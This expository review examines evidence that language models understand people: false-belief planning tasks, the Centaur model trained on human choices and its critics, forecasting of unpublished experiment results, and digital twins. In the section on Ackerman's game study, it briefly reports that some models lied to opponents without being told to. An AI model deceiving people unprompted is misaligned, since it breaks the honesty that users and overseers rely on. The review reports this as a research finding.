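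Beating these programs shows that GPT-5 can track an opponent that is tracking it, and can act on what it learns. This is useful evidence because many conflicts between people have this structure. But the programs don't get bored or frustrated by repeated losses, as people can. The employer program was somewhat closer to a person because the researchers had based it on data from earlier human players, and against that program GPT-5 did only as well as people did.

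Reasoning more deeply can be a disadvantage against people. In a beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, for example two-thirds. A player who follows the logic all the way picks 0 and usually loses, because most people stop after a step or two. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that the best models tested won only 17% of their beauty contest sessions. How poor that is depends on the number of players, since a player in a group of ten would win 10% of the time by chance. When models had to predict an individual's response from demographic details, the best model was right 32.4% of the time. A perfect score is impossible because people with the same details respond differently, but this test is closer to what we need to know than a win against a program.

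### Arranging for someone to be mistaken

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief test. The model receives a list of beliefs and has to bring them about by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia believe that the rings are in the drawer when they are in the cupboard, the model must put them in the drawer while she watches, send her out, and then move them to the cupboard. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or several goals at once.

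The study gave 600 tasks to each of six models and 15 to each of 40 people. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of its tasks and was the only model to do better than people, though its success rate varied more than theirs when the same task moved between settings such as a hotel and a military base. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones for both people and models, because the planner has to control what each character doesn't see.

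Slater and colleagues also asked the models ordinary questions about stories that matched the false-belief tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times higher when it only had to answer questions. GPT-5 showed no clear difference, so at least in this setting it could act on beliefs about as well as it could report them.

Memorised stories are little help with these tasks, so the tasks are good evidence that GPT-5 can plan around what people know. However, the characters go wherever the model sends them and believe whatever they last saw, whereas a real person would want to know why someone kept sending them out of the room.

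### Not noticing what one has missed

Understanding people also means recognising when one's own information about them may be out of date. Ackerman (2026) tested this in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* with a text game played by 28 language models and ten people. The player, a teammate and opponents are in a room where everyone can see objects go into containers. At the end, someone must name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns a point for that person's team. Before that, the player can tell someone something or ask someone a question, with a half-point penalty, or pass with no penalty.

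If the teammate has to answer and was out of the room when somebody swapped the ball for a banana, the player should tell them. If the player has to answer and left while others stayed behind, the player should ask the teammate, because the contents may have changed. There were 26 such scenarios, and always choosing the same action would be right half the time.

When models had to choose without writing down their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. The newest models matched people at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at judging whether it needed to ask. People did about equally well at both. When models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on every task, and some also lied to their opponents without being told to.

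Ackerman also tested whether models that did well without written reasoning were keeping track of beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario had no consistent effect on their scores, but adding changes in what people knew or believed, such as making a teammate's belief false and then true again, lowered them. We would expect this pattern if the models were updating a record of each person's beliefs, and it is hard to explain if they were just matching the story to a familiar type.

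The failure on self-knowledge may have less to do with the self than the paper's title suggests, because the player is told less in that case. The text describes the swap that a mistaken teammate missed, but it describes no swap when the player's own knowledge may be out of date, so the player has to realise that something could have happened unseen. A fairer comparison would leave the teammate's missed swap undescribed too.

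Whatever the cause, the mistake matters outside the game. Suppose a man tells an assistant at breakfast that his wife is furious with him, and that evening he asks it to help him write her an apology. Even if the assistant understood her perfectly at breakfast, it should first ask whether the couple have spoken since, because her feelings may have changed.

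## Centaur: a model trained on ten million human choices

Most tests of whether a model understands people use answers that researchers decided in advance were right. Researchers can also record what thousands of people did and check whether a model predicts it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made Centaur, a language model that takes the record of a psychology experiment and predicts what the participant will choose next.

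### How Binz and colleagues made it

The training data, called Psych-101, come from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The team wrote out each session by hand as plain text, starting with the instructions and then giving everything the participant saw, each choice they made and any feedback. Many of the experiments are simple gambling games in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best. Others involve memory, planning or sorting things into categories.

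Much of the dispute about Centaur concerns one of these games, the two-step task. The player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet, but in the standard version it goes to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player trades with one of two aliens and gets either treasure or junk. If a rocket goes to the wrong planet and an alien there hands over treasure, a player who repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket again, while a player who thinks about how the rockets work will take the other rocket, because it usually flies to that planet. Some people play the first way, some the second, and many mix the two.

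Binz and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of that number. They then adjusted the new parameters so that the model assigned higher probability to the choices people had made. This further training, called fine-tuning, took about five days on a single chip.

### How well it predicts

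The team kept back 10% of the participants for testing. Before each choice, Centaur received the whole session up to that point, including the person's earlier choices, and gave a probability to each possible response. Its score, the negative log-likelihood, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did, averaged over all the choices. Lower scores are better. A perfect prediction scores 0, and giving each of two options a 50% probability scores 0.69. The percentages in the table are these averages converted back into typical probabilities.

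| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of rockets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Gambling game with three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logic questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none available |

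The specialised models are psychologists' own formulas for particular kinds of task. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments, though by a modest margin on average. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison also puts the formulas at a disadvantage. Psychologists normally fit such a formula to each person separately, but the comparison used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in the record.

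The last three rows give results for experiments that were not in Centaur's training data. In the game with three options, the specialised model kept the settings that suited the two-option version and did little better than guessing, so that row mainly shows how badly such formulas transfer. But Centaur also beat Llama in all three rows, and the two models differ only in the fine-tuning.

In one experiment that bears directly on understanding other people, participants predicted how other players would behave in economic games. Some of those players were human, and others were artificial agents whose behaviour had matching statistics. Like the original participants, Centaur predicted the humans much more accurately (64%) than the artificial agents (35%). Both a system with a model of human motives and one that had learned to imitate people's guesses would show this difference.

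### Does it use the task or only the sequence of choices?

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that Centaur relies on patterns in behaviour that don't depend on the task. For example, a player who has pressed the same key nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the game. They found that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a description of the task.

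Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur further on the four tasks it predicts best. It still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they left only the list of choices. They also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text contained. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions.

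The order to answer J is weak evidence for this. It appeared above a record in which the participant sometimes pressed other keys, so anyone trying to predict that participant would have disregarded it too. Deleting the instructions is a better test, but the rest of the record can reveal the rules. In one task, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens. A typical line contains a description of a tree's leaves and branches, the participant's decision to turn it down for 0 points, and the 50 points that accepting it would have earned. After a few such lines, a reader could infer most of the rules without the instructions.

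Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. Liu and Ding suggest the original may have looked more like the training data. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks are too few to refute the whole programme, but enough to shift the burden of proof.

In a larger study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) have since tested the shortcut more thoroughly, on models they trained themselves on Psych-101. They removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage on average. When Oh and Gobet then cut the instructions to a bare minimum and made the details vague, so that "a big white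 square" might become "a shape" and a specific number of points became "some points", the models did slightly worse than guessing. They did worse still when given little more than the list of choices.

So these models mostly use what participants saw and what happened to them. Choices alone were enough for good predictions on two tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average. The collapse in scores may exaggerate how much the models rely on the other information, because the vague wording was unlike anything in the training data, and that alone could have lowered the scores. But a model that relied only on the order of the key presses should have been less affected.

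*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on nine studies of how programmers read code. Participants did tasks such as working out what a few lines of code would print or rating how readable the code was. Centaur matched people's answers better than Llama did. It also relied less than Llama on earlier answers and gained more from information about the task, the opposite of what we would expect if the shortcut criticism were right.

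The criticism therefore holds for some tasks but not for Centaur in general. It still matters when interpreting the headline scores, because a good score on a particular task doesn't show that the model used the instructions.

### Playing a whole session alone

Predicting one choice at a time is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session, because the model sees the person's actual earlier choices before each prediction. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that letting Centaur play on its own, with each of its choices added to the record, is a much stronger test. They ran this test on three experiments. In the horizon task, a two-option gambling game, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, its simulated players varied as real ones do, from those who repeated what had worked to those who planned.

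Namazova and colleagues got worse results. They explain the problem with an example of two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns the odds swap. People notice and change machines several turns later. The rule "same choice as last time" predicts their choices well, missing little except the turn when they change machines. But a program that plays by this rule will tend to stay with its first machine long after that machine has become the worse one.

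Centaur showed this fault to some degree. It predicted choices in the slot-machine game better than Llama did, but when it played alone it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama's own play was closer to the normal pattern. The players whose choices the models predicted in this game were simulated, so the comparison with real people is indirect.

The other two comparisons used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more turns left to benefit from what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task. The disagreement is unresolved, but the teams' different measures may explain it. In a card-sorting test that was not in the training data, players must discover a rule that later changes without warning. Centaur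 stuck to the old rule, or lost track of the right one, much more often than people do.

Science (2025) reports that critics have also complained that Centaur recalls far more digits than people can and gives reaction times too fast for a human. These failures count against it as a model of people, since understanding people includes knowing that they forget long numbers.

Other researchers are more optimistic about simulated sessions. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, but recommends continually checking them against real people. For *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), researchers used Centaur in place of participants in fifty experiments, built theories from its choices, and tested those theories on ten experiments with humans. They report that the theories can generalise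 to people. The experiments consisted of choices between pairs of options, which are probably easier to simulate than noticing that the rules have changed.

### Untrained models and much smaller ones

Centaur's scores would be less impressive if ordinary language models could match them. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues tested this in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (April 2026). They gave a file of information about the two-step task to five general-purpose models without Centaur's training, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51, and the difference between Centaur and the best of them was not statistically significant.

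However, the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure on the current turn, which no human player could know. When the researchers removed this information, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.669 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.688, barely better than a coin toss. The models had come close to Centaur largely because the file identified the aliens that would give treasure, and people tend to choose those aliens. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated the probabilities by asking each question 150 times, so they advise caution in comparing the scores. The experiment shows that a model can score well using information unrelated to the player's mind, but not that an untrained model can equal Centaur.

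Oh and Gobet's results, published in August 2026, are a more serious challenge to the headline figure. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. With enough adjustable parameters added for fine-tuning, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the choices of new people in familiar experiments as well as their reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger.

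Model size mattered much more in unfamiliar experiments. Eight of the models scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the familiar ones, but between 0.79 and 1.03 on eighteen new ones, with the larger models doing better. On familiar experiments, all fourteen beat the best model that hadn't been fine-tuned, but only three beat it on new ones. Binz and colleagues had similarly found that Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, transferred less reliably.

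If a very small model can predict new participants' choices as well as Centaur can, the likelihood ratio for this success is close to 1, so it is hardly evidence of understanding. Predicting choices in a new kind of experiment is better evidence, because training on familiar experiments doesn't guarantee success there.

Binz and his co-authors do not seem to have replied to their critics point by point, and they did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's study. The nearest thing to a reply is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). They assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and found that fine-tuning had improved Centaur's predictions on tasks it had never seen by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Zhu, who had helped to raise the shortcut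 criticism, is a co-author. The result answers the charge that Centaur merely memorised its training experiments, but not the criticism of how it plays whole sessions.

The same paper found that chat assistants predict people slightly worse than the raw models developers build them from. The gap has grown in newer models. One likely reason is that developers train assistants to give correct answers, while people often give wrong ones. An assistant could therefore know that people make a certain mistake and still fail to reproduce it, so a poor fit doesn't prove ignorance either.

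### Prediction and explanation

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) objects that even perfect predictions would not explain anything. Da Pelo and colleagues warn of an "ascription fallacy", which is concluding that a machine works like a person because it behaves like one. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but studying a jet engine doesn't show how a bird flaps its wings. As an example of how Centaur differs from people, they point out that people can hold only three or four items in working memory, while Centaur has the whole session available.

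This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the human mind, but a weaker one to the claim that Centaur understands people, because understanding people doesn't require thinking as they do. However, Centaur's scores measure only how well it predicts which key people press, not whether it grasps why they press it. When it gives the left-hand rocket a 70% probability, we can't tell from that number whether it expects the player to be planning or repeating a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a perfect record of such predictions would not determine the player's motives.

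Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of people playing the two-step task, and the predictions were more accurate than those made from Llama's. Da Pelo and colleagues replied by having language models write out patterns of brain activity, which correlated with real ones at up to 0.93. The prompts included an example of such a pattern, so the models may largely have copied it. The two results aren't directly comparable, but the second is a reason not to read much into a correlation with brain data.

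A good predictor can still help people find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices: participants counted the positive ratings and used the best expert's opinion only to break a tie. This rule fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

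The researchers then examined choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In these cases, people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers had to work out a better explanation themselves, and they arrived at a formula that weighs the number of positive ratings together with the quality of the experts. It fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and anyone can read it.

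Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. A theory that predicts much less than the model does is missing something.

### A better control

Centaur's record gives some reason to think it has learned general facts about how people choose, mainly because it transfers to experiments it was not trained on. There is little reason to think it understands grief, pride or embarrassment, because Psych-101 is mostly about learning and decision-making. The participants are also mainly from rich Western countries. Binz and colleagues hope to add more social psychology to the dataset.

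In their 2026 paper, they also gave language models facts about each participant, such as age, education and any clinical diagnosis, but the predictions hardly changed. This was true even in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour. A person who understood children would expect a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old to play differently.

More tests on held-out participants would add little. A more useful test would keep the earlier choices the same and change one fact that matters to the player. In the two-step task, researchers could stop after a hundred turns and announce that each rocket will now usually fly to the other planet. A model that relies on past choices will predict the same rocket as before, but most people who take in the announcement will switch rockets if they still want to reach the same planet. Another group could be told that the rockets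 have been repainted, which should not affect their choices. Because some players won't pay attention, the researchers would have to run both versions with real people and compare their choices with the model's predictions. Liu and Ding had no such human data for their instruction to answer J.

A further change would turn this into a false-belief test with real behaviour. The rockets would swap planets for everyone, but the researchers would tell only half of the players. In both cases, they would tell the model about the swap and whether the player had been told. To be accurate, the model's predictions for the uninformed players would have to show them still boarding the old rocket until a run of wrong planets made them suspicious.

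## Forecasting experiments whose results were not yet public

A randomised experiment changes one fact and keeps the rest the same, a control that most tests of Centaur lacked. Suppose a library writes to a thousand people with overdue books, and a randomly chosen half get a letter that also says another reader is waiting. If 46% of this half return the book within a week, compared with 40% of the others, the treatment effect (the average difference the extra sentence makes) is six percentage points. Forecasting this effect requires some idea of how much people mind keeping a stranger waiting.

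Forecasting a result before anyone has published it is a severe test in one respect, because the model can't have memorised the answer. Other shortcuts still work, though, such as always predicting a small improvement, which will often be close because many of the interventions that researchers test do a little good. A model's forecasts are evidence that it knows anything about people only if they are more accurate than that rule.

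### What GPT-4 could forecast

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) was an early test that used a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts (0.87). GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated at only 0.07.

In July 2026, Nature published a much broader test, which still used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, writes that Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 American survey experiments, which had 119,330 participants in total and measured 469 effects. The team gave GPT-4 a profile of an imaginary respondent, including age, education, ethnicity and party, then the message that real participants had read and the question they had answered. They asked GPT-4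 to estimate how this person would answer. The researchers averaged the simulated answers for each version of the message and took the difference between the averages as the predicted effect.

*Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects. The predictions were about as accurate as human experts' forecasts. GPT-4 did equally well on experiments published after its training, so memory can't explain its accuracy.

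GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This mistake doesn't lower the correlation between predicted and real effects. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. A forecaster who imagines everyone reading a message carefully and taking it seriously will exaggerate its effect, because many real participants skim. But taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* points out that human forecasters exaggerated too, so the mistake doesn't distinguish GPT-4 from people who plainly understand other people.

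The team also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. Its forecasts correlated less strongly with these results, but the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled experts. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ.

Because of the exaggeration, some researchers propose using models only to rank interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such a ranking is coarser than it looks. A model may list twenty messages from best to worst when it can only separate the better half from the worse half. Comparison with human data is the only way to find out how coarse the ranking is.

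### How Vivalt drew up the questions

The best evidence about recent models comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 20 November 2026). Many economists register an experiment before they have its results by posting a description of what they will do and measure. Vivalt searched two public registries for experiments whose results first came out in 2026 and found 39 papers with registrations detailed enough to use. The papers cover subjects such as whether talking to an AI makes people less lonely, how to motivate job seekers, and whether payments help people keep taking HIV medication.

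Claude Opus 5 drafted the forecasting questions from the registrations, without access to the finished papers, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Each question had to identify an intervention, an outcome, a group of people and a unit. Most of the resulting 14,103 questions had no single matching number in the published paper. Vivalt matched questions to results, converted the results to a common scale and removed poor matches, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The reviewers who judged the matches couldn't see the forecasts, so they couldn't favour questions that a model had got right.

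The models then received the registration and the question, without internet access. They had to give an average forecast and a range.

To avoid leaked results, Vivalt had each model forecast only papers whose results became public after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, whose knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, this meant papers from May onwards. Vivalt also checked seminar abstracts, conference slides, CVs and news reports for earlier disclosures, and excluded the whole paper if any of its results had already been disclosed. It excluded one paper because an author had described a finding to the media, though that finding may have come from a different study.

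Vivalt also asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the 39 papers, but did recall some results from papers Vivalt had already excluded, so the question evidently catches some leaks. A further check doesn't depend on the models answering honestly, as this one does. If a few leaked papers explained GPT-6 Astra's success, removing the papers it forecast best should eliminate its advantage. Vivalt removed up to 10 of the 21 papers, and the remaining forecasts still beat the benchmark.

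A registration can contain clues to a study's results. The one for a study of nursing-home admissions described a pilot in which homes' responses differed by race by 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three measures, and a forecaster could largely copy these figures. That study and one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil, which also supplied pilot findings, account for 594 of GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions. Vivalt limited their influence by giving every paper equal weight in the main comparison. Without the three papers that supplied pilot findings, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error rose only from 0.021 to 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the benchmark.

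### One forecast, and 862

Vivalt's example question is how much certain pricing offers will change the chance that a shop visitor buys something, compared with visitors in a control group. The figures below are invented to show how the marking works.

Effects in different studies come in different units, so Vivalt divides them by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies between people. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, this is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose 10% of the control group buy something, so the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The model forecasts that the offers will add 1.5 percentage points, and gives an 80% chance that the result will be between −0.5 and 4 points. The offers actually add 3 points. This is inside the range, and the error is 0.015 divided by 0.3, or 0.05 standard deviations. A forecast of no effect would have been off by 0.1 standard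 deviations.

GPT-6 Astra's median error over its 862 forecasts was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. In a shop like this one, those errors would be about 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points. The model is clearly better, but if such offers usually add two or three points, an error of 1.6 could still make a good offer look barely worthwhile.

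The table gives mean squared errors on the same 862 questions. Squaring makes large mistakes count for more.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always "no effect" | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error is about 39% below that of the average-effect rule. Some of the remaining error arises because experiments with a limited number of participants measure true effects imprecisely. On the 538 questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, GPT-6 Astra's error is 55% below the rule's. The five best models are too close to rank with only 21 papers. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts also exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4's had, with real effects rising by about 0.86 for each unit in the forecasts.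 But GPT-6 Astra forecast effects directly, whereas GPT-4 had simulated respondents, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

Vivalt also checked the models' calibration, meaning how closely their stated confidence matched how often they were right. A well-calibrated model's 80% ranges should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is statistically compatible with 80%. GPT-5.1's ranges contained it 65.3% of the time, so that model was overconfident.

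A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual studies could be well calibrated by giving the same range every time, wide enough to cover 80% of past results. The models' calibration is therefore less informative than the fact that they gave wider ranges for the effects they forecast less accurately. The width of a range gave some indication of how hard an experiment was to predict, which would help anyone deciding whether to run the experiment or trust the forecast.

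Vivalt tested the models against simple rules but didn't ask people to forecast the same results, so we can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra forecasts them better than an economist would, or better than a sensible person who has never read an economics paper.

### Realistic answers can give the wrong effect

GPT-4 predicted effects by simulating people's answers. Judging such a simulation by how closely its answers resemble real ones can be badly misleading.

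Suppose people who read a message about the climate average 63 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who didn't read it average 60, so the effect is 3 points. One simulation produces averages of 73 and 70. Both are ten points too high, but the predicted effect is right because the errors cancel. Another simulation produces 65 and 59. These averages are much closer to the real ones, but the predicted effect is 6 points, twice the true effect.

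Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, showed that this happens in practice. They had three small models simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate interventions. The simulated answers missed the real ones by about 25 points, nearly as good as simple regressions fitted to human data, which missed by about 23. But the models missed the treatment effects by around 9 points, about twice as much as the regressions did. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, so realistic answers for a country were little reason to trust the predicted effect there.

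To make the simulated answers more realistic, Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar people. The simulated answers improved overall, but the predictions of effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. Claude 3 Haiku's error for the effect on climate-friendly action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

Action was the hardest outcome to predict. Belief in climate change and action against it were only weakly correlated among the human participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. The model seems to have overestimated how much people's worry about the climate leads them to act.

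These models were far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction applies to any model. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. The training brought the models' simulated answers closer to human ones, even in studies the models had not seen. Anyone who wants to use such models to predict treatment effects still has to test those predictions separately.

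### Why averages are easier than persons

Forecasting how a thousand people will respond on average is much easier than forecasting how one of them will respond. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, set out the standard way to separate the two problems. Let Y be what a person does, μ the average for everyone who fits the same description, and f the forecast. The average squared error then has two parts:

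E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + E[(μ − f)²]

The first part measures how much people of this kind differ from one another. No forecaster can reduce it without learning more about the individual. The second part measures how wrong the forecaster is about people of this kind, which a better forecaster can reduce to zero.

Suppose that support for a new tax among married teachers in their fifties averages 55 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20. A forecaster who knows this average exactly will still typically be off by about 16 points when predicting one teacher's answer. If the forecaster instead predicts the average of 400 such teachers, chance differences mostly cancel, and the forecast will be within 2 points about 95% of the time. A treatment effect is a difference between two such averages, so it can be predictable even when individual answers are not.

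An effect on one person can't be observed directly. The borrower who was told that another reader was waiting received only that letter, so nobody knows what she would have done with the other one.

Gao and colleagues measured how much a model knows about individuals by estimating how many real cases a conventional statistical method would need to predict as well. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of people in a long-running American household survey, covering details such as age, job, family and health. To match GPT-4, the conventional method would need at least 590 cases for home ownership, at least 41 for drinking and at least 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, they couldn't show that it would need more than one. A model may therefore know a good deal about one aspect of people's lives and almost nothing about another.

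### Digital twins

A dozen facts about someone leave out most of what makes them an individual. Several companies therefore sell "digital twins", language models given a large amount of information about one real person so that they answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested such twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, finances and other topics. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

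| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Scores on this measure look high because even random answers score 0.629. Giving the model two and a half hours of a person's answers barely improved its accuracy over giving it only details such as age, income and politics.

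The extra answers did help the model tell people apart, as the higher correlation shows. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only demographics might predict 3 for both. The full twins might predict 3 and 5, which gets the order right but is still one point off for each person. But a correlation of 0.20 is low. The twins were also too much alike, varying less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

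Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall in this set-up, and using Centaur as the basis did worse.

Earlier twin studies had reported much better results, partly because they used easier tests. One calculated the correlation across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. Nearly everyone prefers a holiday to a root canal, so a twin can match a person's answers to many questions without any personal information. Another study compared the twins' accuracy with people's consistency when they answered the same questions twice, which is about the best a twin can be expected to do. The twins were 72% accurate, and people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time, so the twins reached 88% of the human figure.

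Before concluding that models understand people in general but not as individuals, one would want to know how well a husband or an old friend predicts the same answers. If they also managed a correlation of about 0.20, the twins' low correlation would be due to the questions. If they managed 0.60, the twins would be missing something that people who know the person can see, and that a counsellor or a mediator would need.

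### What could explain the forecasts besides understanding

Bickley objects that a useful forecast isn't the same as understanding, because it may come from sophisticated pattern-matching. Vivalt's screening makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the results, but two other explanations remain.

The models' forecasts may reflect the research literature more than an understanding of people. A model trained on thousands of papers could have learned how much reminders, payments and leaflets usually achieve. Comparing it with the average effect in Vivalt's other papers doesn't rule this out, because those papers are about different interventions. Vivalt also made a closer comparison, using older studies of development programmes, where the forecast for each study was the average of earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome. After Vivalt adjusted for the size of the effects,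 this method had a squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. But the two sets of studies were different, and the gap could have arisen by chance (p = 0.12).

The other possibility is that the registrations reveal what the researchers expect. Some include calculations of how many participants the study needs, and these often depend on how large an effect the researchers hope to find. A model that took the researchers' guess and reduced it a little might forecast quite well. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be better for longer registrations, which fits this explanation but also fits the models making good use of detail. Repeating the forecasts with the hypotheses and calculations removed would show how much the forecasts depend on them.

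Knowledge drawn from past experiments could still count as understanding if it works when the usual pattern fails. The twins give some reason to doubt that it does. People tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins showed this "default effect" strongly in a classic experiment but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one.

A better test would use interventions for which the usual pattern and people's motives predict different results. Suppose a charity sends some of its donors a thank-you card by courier. A forecaster who relies on the rule that small gifts make people generous would predict more donations. One who understands donors might expect some of them to give less because they are annoyed that their money was spent on postage. A third group could get the same card with a line saying that a local firm had paid for the courier. If the waste annoyed donors, this group should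 give more than the group whose card lacked that line. The model would have to forecast the result for each group in advance and give its reasons, as would some people who have worked with donors but never read the research.

Li and Ji ran a similar test by rewriting the climate messages so that the argument lost its force or supported the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's forecasts of people's beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but its forecasts of their behavior showed no consistent pattern. Nobody seems to have published the same test for a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

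## Looking inside a model for representations of belief and emotion

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from what models say and do. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that such evidence can never prove intelligence, because an unintelligent machine could give the same answers.

### Block's machine

Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's remarks make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they write what a fictional character, Aunt Bertha, would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and types the next line. If someone asks why a widow is humming at her husband's funeral, any wisdom in the machine's answer comes from the programmers. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". He compared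 it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block claimed only that some ways of producing an answer, such as looking it up, rule out intelligence. He did not think a machine has to work as we do to be intelligent. He thought it would be chauvinist to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different mental machinery.

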